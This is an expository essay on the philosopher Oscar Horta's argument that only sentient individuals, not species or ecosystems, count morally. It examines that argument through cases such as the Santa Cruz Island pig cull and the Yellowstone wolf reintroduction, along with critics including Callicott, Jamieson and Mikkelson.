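# Oscar Horta's case against valuing species and ecosystems over sentient individuals

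## Animal ethics, environmental ethics and where Horta stands

Oscar Horta is a Spanish moral philosopher at the University of Santiago de Compostela and a co-founder of Animal Ethics, an organisation that promotes moral concern for animals. He works in animal ethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what people owe to other animals. Much of his writing criticises environmental ethics, which studies the moral standing of the natural world, including species and ecosystems. Horta holds that only beings who can have good or bad experiences count morally in themselves. Species and ecosystems have no experiences, so in his view they matter only because of how they affect beings that do. He concludes that much conservation work is unjustified, because it harms animals for the sake of things that cannot be better or worse off.

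Santa Cruz Island, off southern California, is a typical case of conflict between the two fields. In the 1850s, farmers brought pigs there that went wild. According to the National Park Service's *Feral Pig Eradication Begins on Santa Cruz Island* (2005), the pigs were rooting up native vegetation, causing erosion and wrecking archaeological sites of the Chumash people, while fewer than 100 island foxes remained in the wild. The pigs harmed the foxes indirectly. The National Park Service explains elsewhere that piglets gave golden eagles, until then rare visitors, a year-round food supply, so the eagles settled on the island and hunted the foxes as well. The Park Service and a private charity, The Nature Conservancy, set out to kill every pig. Their programme took two years, cost $5 million and killed 5,036 pigs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Island pig eradication completed*.

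The conservationists were trying to save the fox and nine rare plants from extinction. Jo-Ann Shelton's *Shooting Sheep to Save Sagebrush* describes the general aim of such work as the welfare of the plants and animals that lived in a region before people, especially Europeans, arrived with their "biological baggage". The opponents saw individual animals dying for something they had no part in. According to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Island Foxes Freed*, they believed that the pigs, and the sheep that the authorities also killed, had a right to live there unmolested, regardless of their effect on the ecosystem or the foxes.

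A fox can suffer as much as a pig, so concern for individuals does not automatically favour the pigs. But there were fewer than a hundred foxes and more than five thousand pigs. If each animal counts equally, the cull looks very hard to defend, at least until someone works out its effects on later generations. The public case for the cull relied on the fox's rarity, which is a fact about the species, rather than on any such calculation.

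### The rival views

The dispute is rooted in the notion of moral considerability. A thing is morally considerable if it counts in its own right, and not only through its effects on others. Horta is a sentiocentrist (also called a sentientist), which means he thinks that all and only sentient beings are morally considerable. Sentience is the capacity to have positive or negative experiences. In *Distintos principios, consecuencias enfrentadas*, a Spanish paper on the opposition between animal ethics and environmentalism, Horta (2017) says that a great many animals have this capacity and that living things without a centralised nervous system do not.

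Biocentrism extends moral consideration further, to every living organism. Biocentrists such as the philosopher Paul Taylor argue that things can go well or badly for an oak or a bacterium even though it feels nothing. They still focus on individual organisms, and in that respect they are closer to Horta than to most conservationists.

Environmental holism is the view that wholes matter morally in their own right. Ecocentrists give this standing to ecosystems and biotic communities (all the organisms that live together in a place), while other holists give it to species. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* (2002), the American philosopher Holmes Rolston III thinks a species is usually more valuable than its individual members, because genetic possibilities are lost when it disappears. The defence of the island fox draws at least as much on holism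 about species as on ecocentrism.

Horta (2018), in *Concern for Wild Animal Suffering and Environmental Ethics*, uses "naturocentrism" for the view that things have value because they arose without human action. Some naturocentrists think a natural origin is enough. Others also require certain features, which natural processes must have produced. Ecocentrists and naturocentrists often want the same places left alone, but they disagree about restoration, since an ecosystem that people have rebuilt may function well and still not be natural.

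The word "anthropocentrism" has several meanings in environmental ethics. It can mean that only humans have value, or that nature's value depends on human valuers. Horta uses it as animal ethicists do, for the view that human interests deserve more weight than similar interests of other beings. Someone who holds this view may still care a good deal about pigs. Because it is a way of ranking interests, people can combine it with any of the other views, and Horta thinks most environmental ethicists do.

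On Santa Cruz the five views come apart as follows.

| View | What counts | The pig cull |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiocentrism | Every being that can have good or bad experiences | Pigs, foxes and eagles count as individuals. Plants do not count in themselves, and the fox's rarity adds nothing. |
| Biocentrism | Every living organism | Each pig, fox and plant counts. None counts for more because its species is rare. |
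| Ecocentrism | Ecosystems and biotic communities | Right, if it restores the island's community. |
| Naturocentrism | Whatever arose without human action | The pigs, which farmers brought, lack this value. An island under human management partly lacks it too. |
| Anthropocentrism (Horta's sense) | Human interests ahead of similar interests of others | Depends largely on what people want from the island, such as its wildlife or its Chumash sites. |

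A sentiocentrist could accept the cull if convinced that removing the pigs would spare other animals a greater harm. But they could not count the fox's extinction as a further loss, beyond what happens to foxes and other sentient beings.

Sentiocentrists can accept that organisms depend on one another, as can everyone else in this debate, because that is a factual claim. For example, nobody could have understood the foxes' decline by studying foxes alone, because the eagles that ate them also fed on pigs. Holism is a moral claim, and a much stronger one. Horta warns against a common way of confusing the two, which is to defend an ecosystem on the ground that its destruction would hurt the creatures living in it. He points out that this argument is not ecocentric, because it treats the ecosystem as useful to individuals. An ecocentrist has to say that damage to the community is bad even apart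 from what its members suffer.

### From Leopold to Jamieson

Holism entered modern environmental ethics mainly through the American forester Aldo Leopold. In *A Sand County Almanac* (1949), he proposed a "land ethic". Its best-known maxim is that an action is right when it tends to protect "the integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community" and wrong when it tends to do the opposite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leopold did not support the maxim with a systematic theory. Later philosophers tried to supply one.

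The most influential early attempt was J. Baird Callicott's paper *Animal Liberation: A Triangular Affair* (1980). In his book *Animal Liberation*, published five years earlier, the philosopher Peter Singer had demanded equal consideration for the interests of animals. Callicott rejected many readers' assumption that this was a branch of environmental ethics. He argued that defenders of traditional morality, who restrict full moral standing to humans, and defenders of animals, who extend it to whatever can feel pain, disagree only about where to draw a line between individuals. The land ethic forms the third corner of the triangle because it judges actions by their effect on the whole ecological community. It may therefore require people to shoot white-tailed deer where they have become too numerous, and to protect the lynx, which toys with other animals before killing them. Callicott also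 describes a farmer who, out of kindness, lets dairy cows into a wood on a steep slope for the shade and the varied diet, and ruins the trout stream below.

Callicott moved from ecology to ethics by comparing the land to a body. A person's interests are not the sum of her cells' interests, and vigorous exercise is good for her although it stresses some of her parts. He thought ecology lets us see land as a similar unity. He knew that facts about how nature works do not by themselves show what is good, and he claimed only a strong psychological bond between the idea of a community and the stirrings of conscience. This connection is modest, since a reader can accept every ecological finding and feel no such stirring, or can feel it and wonder whether it is a reliable guide. Another weakness of the comparison with a body is that, unlike a person, a wood has no experiences of its own.

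Mark Sagoff (1984), in *Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics: Bad Marriage, Quick Divorce*, argued on different grounds that environmentalists "cannot be animal liberationists". He distinguished two meanings of Leopold's word "community": a moral community, whose members owe one another equal respect, and an ecological one, whose members merely depend on one another. He thought Leopold must have meant the ecological kind, because the relationships Leopold admired kill nearly every wild animal before it matures. If animal suffering created a duty to relieve it, Sagoff continued, that duty would lie chiefly in the wild, where most of the suffering happens. The programme he drew up to fulfil it included contraceptives in surplus grain, heated dens for animals that would otherwise freeze, and national parks turned into farms. Sagoff argued that an environmentalist has to read this programme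 as a reduction to absurdity, whereas an animal liberationist, at least one who shares Singer's utilitarianism, has to take it seriously.

In *Animal Liberation Is an Environmental Ethic*, Dale Jamieson (1997) rejected the separation of animal ethics from environmental ethics. He pointed to common enemies, including polluters, whalers and the beef industry, but his main argument rests on a distinction between two kinds of value. He held that sentient creatures have primary value, because their lives can go better or worse from their own point of view. Rivers, forests and species have derivative value, which ultimately depends on how they fit into the lives of sentient beings. Derivative value can still be great, and people can value things that have it for their own sake. Jamieson draws a comparison with art. He thinks Churchill may well have been right to move paintings out of London during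 the Second World War to protect them from bombing, even though the resources could have been used to save lives.

Jamieson and Horta start from nearly the same foundation, but Jamieson's theory leaves room for the Santa Cruz cull. If people value the island fox deeply enough, its survival might outweigh the lives of pigs. It is hard to accuse him of sacrificing only animals, since the lives at stake in his own examples are human. He makes it plausible that a person who cares about animals can also love a desert, but he does not offer a way to decide what she should do when the two conflict, such as when someone proposes to shoot the animals to protect the desert. He names the killing of common animals to preserve a rare plant as one of the difficult issues his paper leaves unresolved.

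Callicott himself later softened his position. In *Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics: Back Together Again* (1988), he looked for a common theoretical framework for the two movements. Ten years later, in a reply to Jamieson, he repudiated many of the conclusions of his 1980 paper. He explained that he had drawn the contrast so sharply because people at the time kept confusing concern about extinction with concern about the suffering of individual animals.

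### Horta's position

Horta agrees with the early Callicott and with Sagoff that animal ethics and environmental ethics conflict, and he sides with animal ethics. He told Q and Jojo (2025) some of how he came to this view in *【豆腐国际】Vol.01 Oscar Horta(西班牙道德哲学家)*, an episode of their Chinese vegan podcast. He grew up by the sea in Galicia and caught shrimps and crabs as a small boy, until he saw people boil them alive. He stopped eating animals in about 1993. He later came across the concept of speciesism, the unjustified worse treatment of those who do not belong to a certain species, and decided that defending animals was the most important thing he could do with his life.

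Horta's writing on environmentalism goes back at least to a 2010 paper on wolves, "The Ethics of the Ecology of Fear against the Nonspeciesist Paradigm", in which he opposes reintroducing predators to control their prey and calls for a change in the aims of human intervention in nature. The Spanish paper of 2017 is his most direct statement of the conflict. In it he rejects biocentrism, ecocentrism and anthropocentrism in turn, and his practical cases include the killing of ruddy ducks in Europe and of plant-eating animals on some Californian islands. The 2018 paper is more conciliatory. Horta argues there that environmentalists need not object to helping wild animals as much as one would expect, particularly in places that people have already transformed.

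In the 2025 interview, Horta makes the basic point that "ecosystems or species can't suffer; it's individuals that suffer". He adds that protecting a habitat sometimes helps and sometimes harms the animals in it, so nobody should assume that what is good for conservation is good for animals.

Horta told Q and Jojo that he is an egalitarian. He wants as little suffering as possible, but he also wants to protect the worst-off. He objects that utilitarianism, which favours whatever gives the best total of everyone's good and bad experiences, can approve of leaving some individuals in a terrible state when the total comes out higher. His egalitarianism matters for the older debate because Callicott had traced the case for animals back to Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, and Sagoff had aimed his programme of heated dens mainly at Singer. Horta accepts a duty to help animals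 in the wild without sharing the theory that was supposed to generate it. He sees no reason to care more about someone a hundred metres away than about someone in China, and he thinks obligations to wild animals are as strong as obligations to domesticated ones.

Horta makes three arguments against environmentalism, and a reader who rejects the first may still have to answer the other two. First, he argues that only a being with experiences can be harmed or benefited in the sense that matters morally, so species, ecosystems and non-sentient organisms do not count in themselves. Second, he argues that people who would kill or displace animals for the good of an ecosystem, but would never treat humans that way for the same reason, are applying a speciesist double standard. Third, because most wild animals die soon after they come into existence, often painfully, he concludes that suffering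 outweighs happiness in nature and that people have reason to intervene in natural processes wherever they can reduce suffering without causing greater harm.

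## Why Horta denies that ecosystems, species and non-sentient life count in themselves

### The argument from relevance

In *Relevancia moral y relevancia óntica* (2008), Horta proposes a rule for testing moral criteria: whenever people treat two things differently, the difference they point to has to be relevant to what they are deciding. For example, a serious illness is a good reason to admit someone to a hospital but not to an athletics team, while a seven-metre long jump is a good reason to admit them to the team but not to the hospital. If people are deciding whom to protect from harm, he thinks, the relevant fact is who can suffer harm.

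Horta developed this idea at length in "Moral Considerability and the Argument from Relevance" (2018). A shorter version, Animal Ethics' *The argument from relevance*, has steps that come to this:

1. People should base their decisions on what is relevant to the effects those decisions will have.
2. Giving someone moral consideration means taking into account how a decision can harm or benefit them.
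3. What is relevant to whether a decision can harm or benefit someone is their capacity for harm and benefit.
4. So people should give moral consideration to those who have that capacity.
5. Sentient beings are the ones who have it.
6. So people should give moral consideration to sentient beings.

Biocentrists can accept the first four steps but reject the fifth, because they think a decision can harm an oak. Some holists also reject the fifth, because they think a decision can harm an ecosystem or a species. Other holists say that a thing may deserve protection even if nothing can harm or benefit it, as many people believe of a great painting. They reject an assumption behind the first two steps, that the only effects worth considering are harms and benefits to someone.

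As it stands, the conclusion is also weaker than sentiocentrism. It establishes that sentient beings count, which few environmentalists deny, but leaves open whether anything else does. Catia Faria's chapter *Moral Considerability* (2023) has a similar gap. In a footnote that refers readers to Horta, Faria argues that the capacity to be harmed or benefited is "sufficient grounds" for moral considerability, but in the main text she calls having a well-being a necessary condition too. To show that only sentient beings count, Horta must also show that nothing else has this capacity and that nothing without it matters in itself.

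Horta's case for the first of these claims begins with the idea that only a sentient being can fare well or badly. Intelligence and friendship affect how life can go badly for someone, since a person who understands a threat can dread it and a person with friends can lose them. But a creature with neither can still be in pain, while a rock cannot fare well or badly at all. Animal Ethics' *Dispelling common misconceptions about sentience-centered ethics* (2025) similarly argues that harm requires a someone, and that the capacity for experience makes an individual a someone.

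Some harms, however, are never felt, such as a painless death or never being told that you have won a prize. Animal Ethics replies that both deprive the victim of good experiences. A harder case is an assault on an unconscious person who never learns of it and whose later experiences are no different. Here the organisation says that the assault may violate the victim's preferences, and that preferences depend on sentience. That is a reasonable answer, but if harm can occur without changing anyone's experience, Horta cannot dismiss harm to plants merely because plants would not feel it. He has to argue that harm requires a subject who can have experiences, even when the harm does not affect those experiences.

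### Living things that feel nothing

Horta tests biocentrism mainly by asking what people value in their own lives. Suppose, he writes, that torturers capture you and tell you that you will spend the rest of your life in terrible agony, with no possibility of escape. Most people would think it better to die. Horta infers that people value life for the experiences it contains, not for the mere fact of being alive. This inference is too quick, because a biocentrist can say that being alive is good in itself and that agony is bad enough to outweigh it, much as someone may value a job and still leave because of the boss.

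His second case involves no agony. Horta thinks a healthy heart is good for you because it lets you enjoy life, but that its health would no longer be worth anything if you fell into an irreversible coma. A life without experiences seems to him a void indistinguishable from not existing, and plants and bacteria have no other kind of life. Animal Ethics' *Why we should give moral consideration to sentient beings, rather than living beings* also asks whether relatives should make the same sacrifices for the unconscious body as for a conscious patient who needed special care. The organisation expects most people to say no.

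The coma case depends partly on what a person is. If people are living organisms, the patient still exists but has lost everything that made life worth having. If they are minds or brains, the patient may no longer exist. Horta thinks that on either view people have morally important interests because they can have experiences. The case is stronger than the torture case, since there is no suffering to outweigh the supposed value of life. But it most directly concerns what is good for a being that once had experiences. An oak never had experiences to lose, so a biocentrist may doubt that the standard for a human life applies to a tree.

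The biocentrist philosophers Paul Taylor and Kenneth Goodpaster offer a different standard. On their view, as Horta reports it, a drought harms an oak whether or not anybody wants the tree, and in that sense the oak has a good of its own. This reply keeps the first four steps of the argument from relevance but changes the fifth. If Taylor and Goodpaster are right about harm, Horta's reasoning supports biocentrism.

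Horta answers that they are using "harm" and "benefit" in a different sense from the one that applies to well-being. Animal Ethics asks how a good can be a tree's own if the tree cannot experience it. Mending a table may be good, it says, but it does not benefit the table. The comparison is weak, because people decide what a table is for, whereas an oak grows and repairs itself whether or not anyone has a use for it. Philosophers' disagreement about well-being does not help Horta much either. Faria considers the three standard theories, on which well-being consists of good experiences, satisfied desires, or a list of things that are good for someone regardless of their attitudes. She makes a good case that a sentient animal has a well-being on all three. But a biocentrist could put healthy growth on the list, and then an oak would have a well-being too.

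But even if an oak can flourish, it doesn't follow that its flourishing gives anyone a reason to act. The cholera bacterium can flourish too. Albert Schweitzer, the doctor and philosopher whom many regard as the forerunner of biocentrism, worked in a hospital in Africa. Horta repeats Peter Singer's remark that this work would be objectionable on biocentric grounds because it killed countless germs. Animal Ethics imagines a hospital whose ethics committee has adopted biocentrism. The committee refuses to give an animal antibiotics that would cure its bacterial infection, because there are many bacteria and only one animal.

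A biocentrist does not have to run the hospital this way, because she could hold that living things count unequally, with a bacterium mattering a tiny amount and a dog a great deal. Horta replies that being alive cannot explain this difference, because both are alive. If the biocentrist gives the dog priority because it can suffer, she has adopted a second criterion and become a pluralist, someone who thinks that more than one kind of thing matters in itself. A sentient artificial intelligence would then also have to count, even though it was not alive, so the view would no longer be biocentric.

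This is a good objection to the claim that only life matters, but it does not refute the mixed view, whose supporters may not mind what the view is called. Animal Ethics says that combining a sound criterion with an unsound one gives an unsound result. That is true if it has already shown that life has no value in itself, and its evidence for that is mainly the coma case. People who share the intuition about the coma will probably reject the mixed view, but those who think a living forest has value even if nobody ever experiences it will not.

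Some biocentrists also argue that anyone who values sentience must value life, because every sentient animal known so far is alive. Animal Ethics replies that this makes life valuable only as a means, in the way that a pencil is valuable for writing. Biocentrists can reply that sentience may itself be only a means of staying alive, since pain steers animals away from what would kill them. But the fact that pain helps animals survive does not establish what is worth wanting. People avoid burns mainly because burns hurt, and most would not want to survive if they would be permanently unconscious.

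### Ecosystems and species

An ecosystem is less likely than an oak to be something that can be harmed. An oak is a single organism that grows, heals and dies. In an ecosystem, species arrive and disappear and the climate shifts. Animal Ethics points out in *Why we should give moral consideration to sentient beings rather than ecosystems* that keeping an ecosystem stable would often require continual human intervention. It is therefore hard to say which of an ecosystem's many states is good for it. The philosopher Lawrence Johnson has argued that ecosystems are living entities with an interest in the working of their life processes as a whole. Animal Ethics uses the coma example again to reply that sentient beings have such an interest only because those processes make good experiences possible.

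Horta's other objection builds on his point that defending an ecosystem for its inhabitants' sake is not ecocentrism. If an environmentalist objects to draining a marsh because the frogs died and the herons went hungry, she gives the marsh only instrumental value, like that of a hospital. An ecocentrist would have to call the loss of the marsh bad even if every animal had moved somewhere just as good and no person missed the place. Horta believes that most people value the continued existence of such wholes only because it is good for individuals.

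Horta is probably right that much of ecocentrism's appeal comes from concern for an ecosystem's inhabitants, but the objection does not show that this is its only source. A cathedral can be a useful shelter from the rain and also be worth keeping for other reasons. Similarly, an ecocentrist can mention the frogs first, because their deaths are the most obvious part of the loss, and still maintain that the marsh mattered too.

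Horta reasons about species in the same way, so he thinks the death of the last island fox would be no worse for being the last, unless it affected other sentient beings. Many environmentalists find this very hard to accept. Some also object that an ethic that values nature only for its effects on sentient beings is merely resource management. Animal Ethics calls this objection circular because it assumes that species and ecosystems have value in themselves, which is the point in dispute. The organisation notes that people also need an ethics of income distribution, but nobody concludes that a distribution of income is valuable apart from the people who live under it.

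### Mikkelson's holism

Gregory Mikkelson, an environmental philosopher who criticised Horta's work in 2018, thinks that both sides have misdescribed ecocentrism, which adds to concern for individuals rather than replacing it. He points out that Leopold asked for respect both for the fellow members of the land community and for the community as such. An ecocentrist of this kind agrees with Horta that each pig's suffering is bad, but disagrees about how to compute the value of the whole. A utilitarian adds up the well-being of every sentient animal, while Mikkelson also counts the flourishing of other organisms and gives additional value to features of the whole, such as the diversity of species.

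One way to give value to diversity, which Mikkelson takes from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, is to hold that each additional member of a species adds less to the species' value than the one before. For example, if a species with *n* members has a value of √*n*, two species of 100 animals each are worth 10 + 10 = 20, while one species of 200 is worth only about 14.1. Both cases have 200 animals, so if all the animals have equally good lives, total welfare is the same. A sentiocentrist who cares only about welfare values both cases equally, while Mikkelson's kind of holist prefers the case with two species.

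According to the Rotman Institute of Philosophy's account of Mikkelson's "richness theory", the intrinsic value of each organism stays constant, but the contribution that a group of them makes to the whole falls. His equation for the value of an ecosystem includes relative brain size, diminishing returns and diversity. A pig is therefore worth as much in itself as it would be if pigs were rare, but it adds less to the world's variety because there are thousands of others.

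The result depends heavily on whether one counts animals locally or worldwide. If a population's value is again the square root of its size, the extinction of the last 100 foxes of their kind removes 10 units of value. If the 5,036 pigs that the conservationists killed on Santa Cruz count as a separate population, losing them removes about 71 units, and the cull does more harm than good. If they count as part of a world population of, say, a billion pigs, losing them removes only about 0.08 units, and the cull looks worthwhile before one subtracts what the pigs suffered. The square root is only an illustration, but anyone using a formula of this type has to choose a scale and decide separately how much diversity is worth compared with pain.

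Horta can ask for whom 20 is better than 14.1, since the animals are no better off and there is nobody else in the example. Mikkelson can accept that nobody is better off, because he thinks a world can be better without being better for anyone. He doesn't rely on intuition alone, because he argues that the best explanation of what makes sentient life valuable also implies that non-sentient life and whole ecosystems have value. But a sentiocentrist has a simpler explanation, that pleasure is good and pain bad because of how they feel, and it does not extend to non-sentient life or ecosystems.

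Mikkelson also argues that people who are unsure which theory is right should choose the more inclusive view, because wrongly leaving out something that deserves moral consideration is arguably worse than wrongly including something that does not. Animal Ethics reasons in a similar way about insects. If people treat insects as sentient and they are not, little would be lost, but the opposite mistake could do enormous harm to some of the ten quintillion insects alive. Horta's allies can reply that the cases differ, since the doubt about insects is about whether they have experiences, while the doubt about ecosystems is about whether anything without experiences can matter. But this difference does not remove the problem, because someone who is unsure about a moral question also has reason to be careful.

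The greater difficulty is that including ecosystems can mean harming animals. Let *p* be the probability that the survival of a species matters in itself, *E* the value it has if so, and *W* the net loss of welfare that saving it would impose on animals. *W* matters on both Horta's theory and Mikkelson's. If the values can be compared at all, saving the species is justified only when *p* × *E* is greater than *W*. Someone who gives holism a one-in-ten chance would need *E* to be more than ten times *W*. Mikkelson's argument is therefore a good reason to spare a marsh when draining it would bring little benefit, but a much weaker reason to kill five thousand pigs, because if holism is false they die for something that had no value in itself.

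### Does the argument rule out other values?

Many environmental ethicists are pluralists, who do not think that all value reduces to welfare. They hold that a place's history, scientific interest or cultural meaning can give people reasons to protect it, besides the good it does to animals. A pluralist can agree that a species feels nothing and that extinction does not harm it, while denying that harm is the only thing to consider.

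In his 2008 paper, Horta begins the argument from relevance with a general rule that what is relevant in fact should determine what is relevant morally. He then derives a narrower criterion, that when a decision could harm or benefit someone, a justified distinction must depend on whether someone can suffer the harm or enjoy the benefit. Horta says that his reasoning is valid but that nobody can prove we must accept its starting point, which he treats as a postulate. He accepts it because he thinks the alternative is to make moral distinctions arbitrarily.

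That reason has force against someone who would deny a pig consideration because of its species, but much less against a pluralist. She can accept Horta's general rule and still say that two things were at stake on Santa Cruz, the welfare of the animals and the survival of a kind of fox. Rarity affects whether a species will survive, even though it is irrelevant to whether a pig can suffer. To exclude rarity altogether, Horta would have to add that only harm and benefit to someone can matter in themselves. The pluralist denies this, so an argument that relied on it would assume what it was supposed to prove. Faunalytics' *Value Relevance And Who Deserves Our Moral Consideration*, which summarises the argument of the 2018 paper, acknowledges that people sometimes judge an action wrong although it causes no harm. The summary's case against speciesism also applies "once we accept" that morality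 depends on what is good or bad for someone.

The remaining conflict is between intuitions. The coma case supports Horta, because life without experience seems worthless there. A version of the "last man" case that the philosopher Richard Routley published in 1973 counts against him. Suppose that the last sentient being on Earth, about to die, can press a button that will destroy every remaining forest, and that no sentient life will ever evolve again. Horta has to say that pressing it would wrong nobody and make nothing worse. Jamieson's derivative value gives no reason to spare the forests either, because no one is left in whose life they could have a place. A sentiocentrist can reply that people recoil from the button out of habit, since destroying a forest hurts someone in every real case. That may be true, but a pluralist could similarly explain away the coma intuition by saying that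 people imagine losing their own minds and forget to ask what is good for a plant.

Even so, the pluralist cannot use rarity to discount the pigs' suffering. Horta's criterion applies to that part of the decision, and under it a common animal's pain matters as much as similar pain in a rare one. A pluralist who supports the cull has to count the pain of 5,036 pigs in full and then explain why the survival of the fox species justifies that pain.

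## Conservation that harms animals and the charge of a double standard

A pluralist can hold that the survival of the island fox was worth the deaths of five thousand pigs. Horta's second argument is that hardly anyone who believes this would say the same if the five thousand had been people. *The Ethics of the Ecology of Fear against the Nonspeciesist Paradigm* (Horta 2011), published in the 2010 volume of *Between the Species*, develops the argument through a case in which conservationists release wolves that will kill the animals, rather than killing the animals themselves.

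### Wolves and the ecology of fear

By 1926 people had killed the last of Yellowstone National Park's original wolves. Environmentalists later worried that the park's elk were eating young aspen shoots before they could grow into trees. In 1995 and 1996 the park released 31 wolves from Canada, and by 2008 it had 124. Horta cites estimates that each wolf killed about 22 elk a year and that the northern herd shrank by around half or more. Supporters of a similar plan for Scotland, which lost its last wolves in the 17th or 18th century, hoped that wolves would reduce the damage red deer do to Highland vegetation.

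Wolves also change where elk feed. Elk are easy to see in an open meadow, so where there are wolves, elk stay in the woods and eat bushes and low branches. Ecologists call this an "ecology of fear". In Horta's view, wolves were supposed to protect the young trees more by frightening elk than by killing them. He counts the fear as a harm because it distresses the elk and leaves them worse fed, so that more of them die of other causes and they have fewer young.

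The wolves may not gain much either. Horta thinks that wolves captured and moved for the release would usually have been better off staying where they were. Wolves born later exist only because of the release, so they benefit from it only if being brought into existence can be a benefit. He considers that idea very controversial, since it implies that people who have no children fail to do some good for the children they might have had. Even if the idea is right, about 22 elk die each year to feed each wolf.

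That number overstates the harm, because some of those elk would have starved or been shot by hunters anyway. Leopold even thought predators spare deer a worse fate, because without them deer multiply until they eat all their food and die out. Horta replies that hungry deer have fewer young, which limits how many starve, and that over time continual predation would harm and kill far more animals than a famine. He offers no figures for this. He also doesn't compare wolves with other ways of controlling deer, so he leaves open whether Highland deer would be worse off with wolves than with the stalkers who shoot them now.

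### If the prey were human

According to Horta, at least one of these statements must be true:

1. Reintroducing wolves would be a good measure even if it killed, terrified and starved a number of humans.
2. The harm to the animals that wolves hunt may make reintroduction unacceptable.
3. Human and animal interests must be considered in completely different ways.

Someone who supports the wolves and gives no weight to what happens to the elk must either accept human victims too or explain why humans are different.

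Horta quickly rules out killing humans for conservation, because almost nobody would accept it, not even defenders of the land ethic such as Callicott. This argument relies on what his opponents already believe, so it would not persuade anyone prepared to accept the deaths.

Horta rejects several defenses of the view that human interests matter more than those of other animals. Some people treat this view as obvious or true by definition, which is not an argument for it. Others say that humans rank higher in the order of being or that God chose them, but no one can check whether anybody has such a status. Still others appeal to human intelligence, or to the bonds of solidarity and sympathy between humans. Horta points out that infants and some people with cognitive disabilities lack that intelligence, and that some humans are alone and lack those bonds. If these people still deserve full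 protection, it can't depend on intelligence or bonds. From this and the argument from relevance, he concludes that giving priority to humans is speciesist.

That leaves the claim that harm to the hunted animals may make the release unacceptable. This conclusion is modest, because other considerations could still outweigh the harm. A pluralist who had fully counted the elk's suffering could accept the argument and still support releasing the wolves. The argument is a stronger objection to supporters who never took that suffering into account.

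They might answer that a human has more to lose than an elk. People make plans, and they would dread a wolf pack even when it was far away. Horta can accept this, because he asks for equal weight only for equally important interests. But the difference would have to be enormous to justify ignoring the elk. Suppose an elk's death is only a hundredth as bad as a human's. If 124 wolves each kill 22 elk a year, together they do as much harm as a predator that kills about 27 people a year, and few would accept that many human deaths for the sake of aspens.

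A better defence appeals to rights. Many people think it wrong to kill one human to save several others but acceptable to kill one deer to save several deer. They can oppose releasing wolves among humans because humans have a right not to be sacrificed, whatever the benefits. Horta would then ask why a newborn baby has that right when an elk does not. A common answer is that a baby belongs to a kind of being that normally grows up to reason. Horta thinks each individual's own capacity to be harmed is what matters, so he would regard facts about what is normal for a species as irrelevant. A reader who disagrees with him here can resist the whole argument but still needs a reason for letting wolves eat elk.

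### Sheep on the same hills

Horta finds another double standard in the treatment of sheep. Sheep graze much as deer do and have a similar effect on the vegetation. Scottish sheep farming would also hardly be profitable without subsidies. Anyone whose main concern was the vegetation would therefore start by ending sheep farming. Instead, supporters of reintroducing wolves told farmers that fewer deer would mean less competition for their sheep.

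People also judge wolves' kills by who profits from the animal killed. Where wolves live in Spain, they cause an estimated 80% of sheep deaths from "natural causes", meaning deaths before slaughter. Nobody cites this as a reason to reintroduce wolves, although killing a sheep reduces grazing as much as killing a deer does.

The charge of a double standard is a fair criticism of Scottish land policy, but it is not an objection to holism itself. Conservationists who want both the sheep and the deer off the hills are consistent, and others may have judged that a campaign against sheep farmers would fail.

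### Linkola and Callicott

Holists face a more direct version of the double-standard charge. Humans disturb the biotic community far more than elk or deer do, so a holist who would sacrifice deer to protect it seems to have a stronger reason to sacrifice people. According to Horta, the Finnish writer Pentti Linkola supported mass killing of humans for the sake of the environment, and most environmental theorists reject his views. Horta does too, but counts him among a tiny minority of "more or less consistent environmentalists". He thinks the rest apply their holism to animals and abandon it when humans would be the victims.

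Callicott avoids Linkola's conclusion with two rules. Horta explains in his 2017 Spanish paper that Callicott pictures a person's obligations as concentric circles, with the people closest to her at the centre and other morally considerable things further out. When obligations conflict, the interests of those in closer circles take priority, and more important interests weigh more than less important ones. Horta concludes that Callicott's ecocentrism is subordinate to human interests.

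Calling this inconsistent goes too far, because a person can apply the same two rules in every case and still reach different verdicts about humans and elk. But anyone who adopts these rules can no longer decide what is right by the good of the biotic community alone, and needs a separate justification for placing humans nearer the centre. The rule about important interests could even favour the elk, whose interest in staying alive is much stronger than a visitor's interest in seeing a wolf.

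### Whether closeness justifies the difference

Callicott's justification is that people belong to nested communities, each with its own duties. The family is within humanity, humanity is within what he calls the mixed community of humans and domestic animals, and that is within the biotic community, which includes wild elk. The idea has some appeal, since most people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers. It also does not depend on species alone, because it places a pet dog nearer the centre than a wolf, its close relative.

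But favouring one's own children has limits. A mother may feed her child before a stranger's, but that doesn't entitle her to set wolves on the stranger's child to save a forest she loves. Closeness can give people stronger duties to help those near them, but it is a weak justification for harming others.

Closeness also doesn't separate humans from wild animals in the way Callicott's view requires. A hermit on another continent is as much a stranger to a Scottish conservationist as any deer, and perhaps more of a stranger than the deer she sees every morning, yet she would not release wolves near his hut. Callicott can reply that the hermit belongs to the human community. But if being human is enough to belong, the reply relies on species rather than closeness. If belonging requires actual ties, the hermit is not protected, which is Horta's point about humans who are alone. Horta also rejects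 the distinction between the mixed and the biotic community, since wild and domestic animals can both be harmed, and he doubts that relations based on aggression can properly be called a "community".

The philosopher Clare Palmer published a more careful relational view in 2010. She holds that people have a duty not to harm sentient animals, including wild ones, but that duties to help depend on relationships and history, such as whether people bred the animal to depend on them. A farmer may owe hay to his cow but not to a wild deer. This difference isn't based on species, so Palmer largely escapes the charge of speciesism.

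However, her view does not help supporters of wolf reintroduction. People who capture wolves, transport them and release them among elk are doing something to the elk, even though the wolves do the killing. A person who released wolves beside a village school could not excuse it by saying that releasing a predator is not the same as harming its prey.

### Whether other animals gained

Mikkelson thinks Horta is wrong about Yellowstone even if only sentient animals count. He argues that with fewer elk browsing, willows and aspens flourished and gave food or shelter to beavers, bears, fish, songbirds, amphibians and many other animals, whose numbers rose. Although elk and coyotes lost, scores of species gained. Even bison, which wolves sometimes eat, did better because they had less competition from elk.

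Mikkelson accuses Horta of considering only the negative effects, which is not quite fair. In the wolf paper, Horta mentions that after wolves disappeared from parts of the United States, coyotes became more common and killed more pronghorn antelopes, so bringing wolves back might spare some animals. He writes that there would be strong reasons to support reintroduction if its total effect were less suffering. He objects that researchers had studied biodiversity and ecological balance but never total welfare. The harm to the elk was certain, and he takes it as a reason against reintroduction, though other facts could outweigh it.

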